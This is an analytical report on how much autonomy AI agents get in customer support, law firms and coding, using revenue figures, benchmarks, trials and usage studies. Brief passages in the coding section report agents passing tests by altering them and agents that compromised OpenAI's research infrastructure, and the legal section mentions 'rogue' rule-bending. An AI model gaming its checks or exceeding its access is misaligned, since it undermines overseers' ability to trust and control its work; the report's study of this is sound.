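Typical support agents have high autonomy, a narrow scope and short tasks, but the three forces explain some of these traits better than others. Labour savings best explain the autonomy. If an employee earning $30 an hour spent two minutes reading each conversation before approving the reply, the reading would cost $1, as much as Fin's fee. Most mistakes also cost too little to justify that expense.

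Liability and the cost of checking agents' work help to explain their narrow scope, and Salesforce's overly helpful agent showed the risk of a broad mandate. But businesses' lack of demand for unrelated skills may matter just as much. Salesforce says that Fin runs on Apex, a model built for customer support, and that Apex resolves more requests than the leading general models. If that advantage lasts, narrow scope will bring better performance as well as lower risk. But the scope isn't fixed, and Sierra is already moving beyond support.

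Customers mostly bring short problems, which is enough to explain the short tasks without any of the three forces. A shop whose refunds take six minutes would gain little extra from an agent that can work for a whole day.

Buyers seem to want agents to have less autonomy on support requests that take many steps. Intercom introduced its planned handoffs for complex cases such as subscription changes and disputed transactions. This is weak evidence that buyers sometimes trade autonomy against task length in customer support, because the longer cases may also involve more money. A buyer might want a person to decide a $2,000 dispute even if it took only one step.

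This account explains customer dissatisfaction less well. The business chooses the agent and keeps the savings, but the customer spends the time arguing with it. That time affects the business only if unhappy customers leave, complain or call again. Klarna's renewed interest in human support suggests that these costs can be large enough to matter. They probably matter less where customers can't easily switch, as with an insurer their employer chose. Such a business may let its agent do more alone than its customers would like.

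## How much do law firms let AI do alone?

Law firms let AI do large jobs but expect a lawyer to review the result before a client, court or opponent relies on it. A shop can let an agent do a much smaller job, such as paying an $80 refund, without anyone reading the conversation. Harvey's *How AI Agents are Changing the Way Lawyers do Legal Work* (2026) calls lawyer review "non-negotiable", although Harvey sells the agents and might be expected to promise more autonomy. The review also benefits Harvey, because a lawyer who approved a bad contract will find it harder to blame the software.

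### What the products do

The American company Harvey and the Swedish company Legora are two of the largest sellers of AI for lawyers. Their products do four main kinds of work.

| Work | What the system does | What the lawyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Searches legal sources and the firm's own documents, and answers with citations | Opens the sources and decides whether they support the answer |
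| Document review | Extracts clauses from a large set of contracts into a table | Checks the clauses and decides which ones matter |
| Drafting | Writes a memo or contract, or marks up the other side's draft | Edits the text and takes responsibility for it |
| Multi-step workflow | Plans a job, then researches, reviews and drafts in one run | Sets the goal, may approve the plan, and signs off on the result |

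A company buying a competitor may need to know which of the competitor's contracts the other parties could cancel after the sale. Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026) explains how Legora's agent handles this kind of review. A lawyer describes the assignment, and the agent chooses its tools and works through the steps. It can put the relevant clauses in a table, link each finding to the original document and prepare a list of issues for the lawyer.

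Harvey's agents start with a plan. If a lawyer asks for a mark-up of a services agreement, the agent may ask whether to focus on liability or cover all the important terms. According to Harvey's *Delegate the Work. Own the Judgment*, the lawyer can approve the plan first or let the agent do the whole job without stopping, and can schedule recurring jobs. An agent can therefore have a lot of autonomy during a job but very little once the job is finished.

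Actions that reach people outside the firm are riskier than drafts. Bloomberg Government's *Use Agentic AI Thoughtfully for Greatest Benefit in Legal Ops* contrasts a system that recommends contract terms, which carries minimal risk, with one that signs binding agreements by itself. Similarly, in marketing, members of a panel covered by Thomson Reuters were happy for an agent to develop a business idea overnight, but not for it to contact the potential client.

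These products are narrow only in that they serve one profession. Harvey offers more than 500 ready-made agents, for fields from bankruptcy to environmental law. Harvey's founders rejected the usual advice to start with one task, such as drafting confidentiality agreements, according to *Harvey's strategic evolution* from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. Some firms restrict their own tools much more. Law Gazette reports that Addleshaw Goddard's in-house system is not connected to the main legal databases, so it does not answer legal questions and instead directs lawyers to the firm's research page.

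### How much are lawyers buying?

Harvey has passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue and has more than 3,000 customers, including 80% of the top 100 law firms (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). It had 1,300 customers in March (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*). Legora has passed $200 million in annual recurring revenue, and more than 140,000 legal professionals use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides*).

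Harvey therefore earns roughly as much as Sierra, whose support agents mostly work without an employee's approval. So buyers will also pay a lot for agents whose work they have to review. This makes sense because lawyers' time is expensive. Legora's revenue is about $1,400 a year per user, which a lawyer charging $400 an hour bills in three and a half hours.

Usage figures are harder to interpret. In *We just raised another $550 million*, Legora's chief executive, Junestrand (2026), writes that daily users spend more than two hours a day on the product. They seem to be working alongside the tool more than delegating to it, though they may spend some of that time reviewing finished work. Harvey counts more than 700,000 agent tasks a day, but a task could be anything from a quick comparison to a full draft.

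LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) reports a LexisNexis survey in which 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms in the UK described themselves as completely dependent on AI. They may still read every line of its output before they send it.

### Why legal work is expensive to check

For a memo with 30 citations, confirming that each case exists takes perhaps a minute, and software can do most of it. Checking that each case supports the memo's argument takes longer, because a lawyer has to open the case and read the relevant passage. At six minutes per citation and $400 an hour, this second check takes three hours and costs $1,200.

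Good citations help lawyers check an agent's work faster. Harvey claims that a lawyer can review a mark-up in minutes if each change cites the clause that prompted it, but must re-read everything if there are no citations. However, citations only help a lawyer check what the agent wrote, and the agent may have left something out.

Suppose the agent reviews 200 contracts and misses a cancellation clause in two of them. A lawyer who re-reads 20 contracts at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. To have a 90% chance, the lawyer must re-read about 137, which removes most of the benefit of using the agent. Random samples work well for refunds because a shop mainly needs to know the average error rate, but in an acquisition, one missed clause could cost more than the whole review.

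The client may not discover the omission until the other party cancels the contract, perhaps years later. By then the firm may have used the same agent on hundreds of other deals.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives some idea of how often agents' finished work is incomplete. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion listed for that task. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model in May 2026 passed 7.1% of tasks, at about $51 per task. By 19 November, the best score in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) was 27.1%, at about $11 per task. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the test, which included removing 17 criteria that no agent could meet.

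That best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual criteria. Both figures can be true because small gaps add up. An agent that met each of 35 independent requirements 96.3% of the time would meet all of them in only 27% of documents. The reviewer has to find about one missed requirement in every 27 without knowing which documents are complete.

For some models, omissions are now a bigger problem than hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination, which is a false statement that would mislead the reader about something important. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the highest score, 20.8%, and made only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so they can explain very few of its failures. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, compared with Astra's 94.4%, but made 1.68 material hallucinations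 per task and scored only 8.9%.

These tests are limited evidence about law firms. AI judges graded the work, and the leaderboards include no human lawyers, who might also miss a few criteria. The hallucination check compares the work with documents supplied for the task, so it does not measure how often a model invents a court case.

### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known example of AI-invented cases, a lawyer filed a brief citing several plausible decisions that did not exist. In 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. e-Discovery Team's *Cross-Examine Your AI* notes that courts now sanction lawyers who paste AI answers into briefs without questioning them.

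Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By November 2025 it had passed 500 cases worldwide and he was adding two or three a day, a rate that would double the total by mid-2026. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves. The database also misses any inventions that nobody noticed.

Fines of a few thousand dollars have been common, but some penalties are much heavier. In 2025 two American firms had to pay about $31,000 over a brief in an insurance dispute, and a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar. Employers may also punish lawyers. ITPro's *Legal professionals face huge risks when using AI at work* reports that Morgan & Morgan called filing invented case law a fireable offence, after a judge in Wyoming sanctioned its lawyers in a suit against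 Walmart.

The cost of checking does not explain very well why lawyers file briefs that cite invented cases. Suppose an AI tool invents a case in 5% of briefs, and the court always notices and fines the lawyer $5,000. The expected fine is $250 per brief. Looking up whether 20 cases exist takes 20 minutes, or about $133 of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, so even a lawyer who cared only about the fine should do it. Reading all 20 properly might cost $800, which is more than the expected fine, so most of the incentive to read them has to come from duties to the client and the risk to the lawyer's career.

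### What the professional rules require

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies existing professional duties to generative AI. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand a tool's abilities and limits, and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The duty of supervision requires managers to set policies and train their staff. Lawyers may not rely on AI alone for work that calls for professional judgement. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules.

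These duties don't require a lawyer to approve every step, and a lawyer who has tested a tool on similar documents may need to check less of its output. The lawyer is still responsible for the work, much as a partner is responsible for a junior's draft. Under American federal rules, signing a court filing also certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry.

Professional rules reinforce liability, and they may require a firm to check an AI tool's work even when the firm calculates that an unchecked error would cost less than the check. Better insurance would not remove this duty, but a more reliable tool could reduce the amount of checking required.

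### What controlled trials have found

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 127 upper-level law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, or without AI. Vincent AI is a legal research product that retrieves sources before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

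At constant quality, a productivity gain of 34% saves about a quarter of the time, and a gain of 140% saves 58%. In an earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023), GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. The newer tools seem to have improved both speed and quality, although o1-preview introduced some hallucinations. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI.

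The trial measured assistance, because the participants, who were students, controlled every task and decided what to hand in. Both tools they used are now old. In a far more optimistic illustration from Harvey, a first-year lawyer who used to spend 40 hours marking up an agreement spends five reviewing an agent's version. That 88% saving is well above the best result in the trial. Stronger models may make it possible, but the trial does not show that a lawyer could find an agent's omissions in five hours.

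### Can a narrow job earn more freedom?

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system can handle a claim from the reminder letter, priced from £2, to the trial documents.

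The authorisation came with limits. The system cannot propose case law, the most notorious source of invented material, and it needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the firm does, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and only samples later.

Narrow scope helped Garfield get a licence and shifted some routine approvals from a lawyer to the client, but it did not remove the need for approval. The client is well placed to notice a wrong invoice number or a debt that the customer has already paid. Procedural mistakes are harder for the client to spot, so the client's approval can replace only part of a solicitor's check.

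The prices depend on solicitors checking a sample of letters instead of every one. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, reading a £2 letter for 36 seconds uses up the whole fee. Sampling is much safer here than in an acquisition because the letters, like refunds, are numerous and similar, and a mistake in one does little harm. The regulator's decision on whether to accept samples in place of full checks matters more for autonomy than the original authorisation did. One firm's experience doesn't show whether regulators would allow sampling for other narrow jobs, such as wills, where a mistake may be discovered only after the client has died.

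### Who gains when a lawyer saves time?

Many law firms bill by the hour, so saving time can reduce their income. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey To Roll Out Agentic Workflows* (2025) argues that agents bring limited benefits to a firm whose business model is at odds with efficiency, except on work it cannot bill. *Formal Opinion 512* adds to the problem because it allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for time they actually spend, including time reviewing the AI's output.

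In Harvey's example, a job falls from 40 hours to five. Suppose the firm charges $400 an hour and pays its lawyers the same salaries either way, and a company's own lawyer costs $150 an hour.

| Who uses the agent | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm billing by the hour, with no other work to do | Earns $16,000 | Earns $2,000 |
| Firm billing by the hour, with other work for the 35 hours | Earns $16,000 | Earns $16,000 |
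| Firm charging a fixed $16,000, with other work for the 35 hours | Earns $16,000 | Earns $30,000 |
| Company that stops sending the job to a firm | Pays $16,000 | Pays $750 |

Junestrand argues that there has always been more legal work than lawyers to do it. If so, most firms are in the second row, where the agent does them no harm but earns them nothing extra. They may still buy it to attract clients with lower bills, or because competitors have it.

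Hourly billing also gives firms little financial reason to shorten their review of an agent's work, because they get paid for that time, whereas a firm on a fixed fee bears the cost itself. Some of the human supervision in law may therefore reflect how firms charge as well as how much they trust the agents.

A company's own legal department has a clearer interest in saving time than a law firm does. Harvey describes departments whose work is growing while their staff numbers stay flat or fall. In-house teams provided 42% of Harvey's revenue by about June 2026 and were growing faster than law firms, according to Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens*. They also made up more than 40% of Legora's new customers in the third quarter. These figures fit the theory, but buying the products doesn't mean in-house teams check the output less. They also bear the cost of a bad contract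 directly, which gives them a reason to check it.

Legora charges by how much work its product does, which Junestrand describes as getting paid when customers get value. This ties price to results less closely than the outcome pricing common in customer support, since customers pay for flawed drafts as well as good ones. A vendor could hardly charge for each correct contract review, because nobody may know for years whether the review was correct.

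### Can supervision wait until the work is finished?

Lawyers were still wary of agents in late 2026. The Information reported in *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* that many executives expect white-collar workers, especially those outside software engineering, to need time before they can use the latest tools effectively. In November 2026, Legal Futures asked in *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* whether "rogue" behaviour by general models held lessons for legal practice.

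Some of the doubts are about quality. Law360's *Legal Enters 'AI Slop Phase' As Atty Replacement Fears Loom* (2026) quotes Danielle Benecke, head of applied AI at the law firm Baker McKenzie, on a growing sense that law had entered an "AI slop phase", with legal analysis becoming plentiful. If drafts are easy to produce, the scarce resource is the time of people who can tell which ones are good.

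Other doubts concern actions that nobody sees. Above the Law's *Autonomous AI in Law Firms* (2026) imagines an agent that answers prospective clients, updates case records and routes documents. It asks who would notice if the agent misunderstood a message. A final check would come too late, because the agent would already have acted.

There is a good case for letting AI do research and drafting under supervision. Karen Jacks of the law firm Bird & Bird told Law Gazette that supervision is "part of the business of law" with or without AI. A partner doesn't watch a junior write each paragraph, and a draft has no effect until somebody sends it. Human lawyers also make mistakes. In the Financial Times' *AI agents still need a human in the mix for legal tasks*, Junestrand recalls a financial company that worried because Legora's agents and the company's lawyers had reached different results on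 old deals, but the lawyers turned out to be wrong. As Legora's chief executive, Junestrand has reason to choose a flattering example, but AI's error rate should still be compared with a human's rather than with perfection.

Reviewing only the finished work can still waste the lawyer's time if the agent misunderstood the job. Suppose this happens in 10% of jobs, and the lawyer realises it only after a five-hour review. Reading the plan first would save half an hour on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes 15 minutes. Harvey recommends approving the plan and checking sources partway through, even though its product can run without either. Agents can also do some of the checking. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that reviewed and revised their drafts passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks, a large difference when the best model passed only 7.1%. But this was a correlation, and the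 better models may have revised more often.

Law firms can therefore give AI longer tasks and drop many of the approvals along the way, while keeping the final approval before work leaves the firm. Up to that point, the AI's autonomy increases with the length of the task.

The final check may get harder as firms delegate more. Harvey concedes that a lawyer who has never prepared questions for a witness cannot tell when an agent's list is missing the key question. Some firms have junior lawyers draft sections by hand before comparing them with the agent's version. This preserves the skill that review requires, but it uses some of the hours the agent saved.

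## How far do coding agents work alone, and on how long a task?

Programmers can find many of an agent's mistakes by running its code, whereas lawyers have to read an agent's work to find them. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do much of this testing themselves. They read a program's files, edit them, run the program and respond to errors, often many times before they hand the work back.

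### Why code suits delegation

Most professional software comes with automated tests, small programs that check whether the main program works as it should. Suppose an agent gets a change right on 60% of its attempts, and the tests catch 90% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 attempts, 60 are right and pass, 4 are faulty and pass, and the agent tries again on the 36 that failed the tests. Only about 6% of the changes that reach a person are then faulty, compared with 40% without tests, and nobody has spent time on the rejected attempts. If the tests caught only half of the faulty changes, the figure would be 25%.

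The agent can also run the tests partway through a long task and fix an error before later steps depend on it. It therefore gets the frequent checks that long tasks need without taking up anyone's time.

Most of a coding agent's mistakes are easy to reverse. Programmers use version control, which stores every earlier state of the files, and the agent can work on a separate copy. Its changes affect nobody until someone merges them into the main program. If the changes are bad, the programmer deletes the copy and loses only the money spent on computing and the time spent reviewing them.

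Buyers of coding agents are also unusually well placed to judge them, and even to build them. A programmer who sees an agent repeat a mistake can write a test or an instruction that prevents it, whereas a shop or law firm might have to ask the vendor. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 26.6% of Codex users had adopted "skills", reusable instructions for complex work that they can share with each other.

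### What the tests miss

A test can check only what somebody thought to test. Suppose an agent builds a page that shows customers their invoices. The page could pass every test and still have a serious security flaw that no ordinary user would notice, such as showing another customer's invoice when someone changes a number in the page's address. Design flaws can be just as hard to see. An agent might copy the same tax calculation into five files, which works until the tax rate changes and someone updates only four of them.

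*SWE-bench*, a well-known coding benchmark, tests whether AI can fix real problems in open-source software. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, rejected half of the AI changes that had passed the benchmark's tests because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Newer models may do better, but the tests would not show it.

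Agents can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by changing the test. When METR tests AI, software flags suspicious runs and several people then review them. If the same agent writes both the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong in the same way. If nobody has read either, the mistake may stay hidden until the program fails, and then nobody on the team will know how the program works.

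Reverting an agent's change to a file does not undo whatever else the agent did while it was running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service it uses for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

### How long does Claude Code run before it stops?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much programmers let an agent do alone by measuring turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

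The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

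By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. This makes sense, because users who no longer approve each action have to watch the agent and interrupt it to stop a mistake, rather than refuse permission.

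Anthropic sees this as a gradual build-up of trust. But the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) from products other companies build on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field for more than a few percent. 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. But counting calls overstates software's share of agents, because a coding agent makes many calls for each job.

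All of this data comes from one provider. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of the underlying data. In manual checks, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

### Who decides what to build?

An agent can work through a long turn on a goal that a person chose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

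Each prompt led to around ten actions, and a typical session had about four exchanges. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

Users who knew more about the subject got more work from each prompt. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task on a five-point scale. Novices got about five actions per prompt and experts got 12. Much of this gap comes from other differences, such as the type of work and the model. After allowing for those, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from the bottom to the top.

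Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. A session counted if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. People outside software did almost as well as programmers, at 26% compared with 30%. This suggests that users who know what a program is for can judge the result, even if they couldn't have written it. But Anthropic does not know whether anyone went on to use the code.

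Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%, an early sign that coding products are becoming more general. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and they probably include the most autonomous work.

### Bigger requests, and several agents at once

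Codex users are asking for longer tasks, according to OpenAI's figures. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that this share was 25.6% by June, which implies that it was around 3% in January.

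The study measures requests rather than finished jobs, and it counts a user who has made just one large request. A model estimated the task times from a 0.1% sample of users who allow OpenAI to train on their data. The Next Web points out that every figure in the study comes from the company that sells the product.

More than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at the same time at some point each week. OpenAI says the top 1% of daily users among its staff regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work in a day, which requires running several agents in parallel. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures running time rather than output, because an agent may produce far more or far less in eight hours than a person does.

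Over about six months, the researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Citing a later OpenAI update, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November agents were completing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. Their success depended heavily on the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

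### What METR's time horizon measures

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. It runs the agent six times on every task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length:

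**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)**

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the length at which the chance of success is 50% (the 50% horizon), and *b* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, according to the latest estimate, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its estimates in December 2025, could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours. The new figures come from an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

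A buyer usually needs an agent to succeed more than half the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to ten hours if *b* is 1, but only up to four hours if *b* is 0.6. Estimating *b* is difficult. In March, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons.

The test has also had few long tasks. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version took eight hours or more. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes this wide range partly to models being able to complete nearly all of the test's tasks.

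The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

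### Why agents don't run for a week

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that the agents complete. In early 2026, Anthropic compared Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It acknowledged that the two are not directly comparable, but concluded that models can handle more freedom than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

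That comparison is weak evidence of a gap. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, it does almost five hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the longest turns may already have been close to the horizon. The median turn is far shorter, but many requests are for small tasks, such as renaming a button.

Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff could evidently be less involved without getting worse results, but the models also improved during those months, so this doesn't show that the earlier models could have managed with less help.

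METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times were new to each project, so an employee who already knows the code might finish a "five-hour" task much sooner. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the 80% horizons implied by METR's trend with real tasks inside two AI companies and finds the horizons 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His figures put OpenAI's real 80% horizon at about 12 minutes.

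Part of that gap may come from the requests. Real users ask for impossible things, change their minds and leave out information, which can look like the agent's failure. His comparison also relies on extrapolating METR's trend from other benchmark scores. Still, a manager deciding whether to leave an agent alone cares about failures whatever their cause. If agents fail one in five requests that would take a person 12 minutes, frequent interruptions may be sensible, and agents may be capable of little more autonomy than they already have.

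### Does delegating code save time?

METR's first trial, from early 2025, is now mostly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

A second trial began in August 2025 with better tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it cut task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out no effect.

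Both are probably underestimates, because the developers who expected the most from AI often refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out such tasks lowers the measured saving. For example, if AI saves 10% of the time on six tasks in ten and 50% on the other four, the average saving per task is 26%. If developers withhold two of those four, the average falls to 20%.

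The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off more developers. Agents also made it harder to define how long a task took, since people often did something else while the agent worked. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20% after allowing for the missing developers and tasks, but it uses assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

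Workers' own estimates are much higher. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% productivity boost, according to O'Reilly. In early 2026, technical workers surveyed by METR put the increase in the value of their work at 1.6 to 2.1 times, according to VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. The first trial gives some reason to doubt such estimates, but it is just as hard to believe that developers who turn down paid work to avoid coding by hand gain nothing from AI.

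No trial seems to have measured the saving with the models of late 2026. METR's pilot with Fable 5 found a large advantage over an older model on one task, so the 2025 results are probably now too low, by an unknown amount.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a change to a program takes four hours to write and an hour to review. With an agent, the programmer spends 20 minutes giving instructions instead of writing the change, but the review still takes an hour. A rejected change requires more instructions and another review.

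| Arrangement | Finished changes in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|
| A person writes the code | 8 |
| An agent writes it, and reviewers accept everything | 30 |
| Reviewers accept half | 15 |
| Reviewers accept half, and instructions take half as long | 17 |
| Reviewers accept half, and review takes half as long | 24 |
| Nobody reviews the code | 120, of which 60 are not good enough |

The agent cuts writing time by more than 90%, but output doesn't double because half its work is rejected. Speeding up code review then helps much more than making the agent faster to instruct. The last row shows why a team might stop reading the code altogether. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm 60 bad changes a week would do, which is tolerable in a prototype but could be ruinous in a payment system.

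Some evidence supports this pattern. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in final output because the human work that followed was a bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Attention is also limited, and some heavy users say supervising several agents at once leaves them mentally fried, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

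A second AI agent can also review the code, and may well find many of the security and design flaws that tests miss. Someone must still decide whether the program does what the business needs. That may explain why people in Anthropic's sessions handed over most of the execution but kept most of the planning.

### Did buyers want this, or did the models improve?

Better models explain most of the increase in horizon. METR's tasks don't change with demand, so a higher score on them means a more capable system. Demand may still have contributed indirectly, because AI companies have good reason to improve the abilities customers pay for.

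Tests make the two causes hard to separate. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding because software can check the answers automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it works less well where success is vague or slow to confirm. In METR's update, models also had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A good set of tests therefore makes the work easier for the buyer to check and helps the developer train the model. Either effect could explain why coding agents gained autonomy and horizon together.

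How long agents work alone in actual use seems to depend more on the users. Anthropic argues that if only the models had mattered, the longest turns would have jumped with each release, but they grew smoothly. This is some evidence, but people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement in the model could appear as a gradual change in use.

Codex is a better comparison because different groups had access to similar technology. In the four weeks before mid-June 2026, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users used it, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations and almost everyone at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption also depends on things like access to files, workers' skills and how work is reviewed. Price must also matter, since OpenAI's staff can use as much as they like.

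None of this shows that longer tasks make autonomy more valuable. The most relevant figures come from Anthropic's sample of tool calls, in which people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. This pattern would appear if autonomy were more valuable on longer tasks, which need more approvals. At ten seconds each, ten approvals take under two minutes, but 200 take over half an hour and keep the user at the desk. The pattern could also appear if experienced users choose harder tasks and dislike approvals for unrelated reasons, and Anthropic could not tell how experienced these users were.

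Programmers stay involved when an agent works on hard tasks. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and users interrupted it more. Coding buyers appear to stop approving each action as tasks grow but keep steering the agent, unlike the support departments that hand their most complicated cases to a person.

Anthropic could test whether autonomy increases demand for agents that can do longer tasks by turning on automatic approval for a random half of new users, in a sandbox where mistakes do no harm. If those users gave Claude Code longer tasks than the others did, with the same model and price, autonomy would be increasing that demand.

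## What do people and firms pay general assistants to do?

General assistants have far more users than coding agents, but few of those users pay. ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by 2 November 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead cited by Sacra. Earlier that year, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted more than 50 million subscribers, about one for every 18 users.

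Google's Gemini is ChatGPT's closest rival among consumers. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% would use Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

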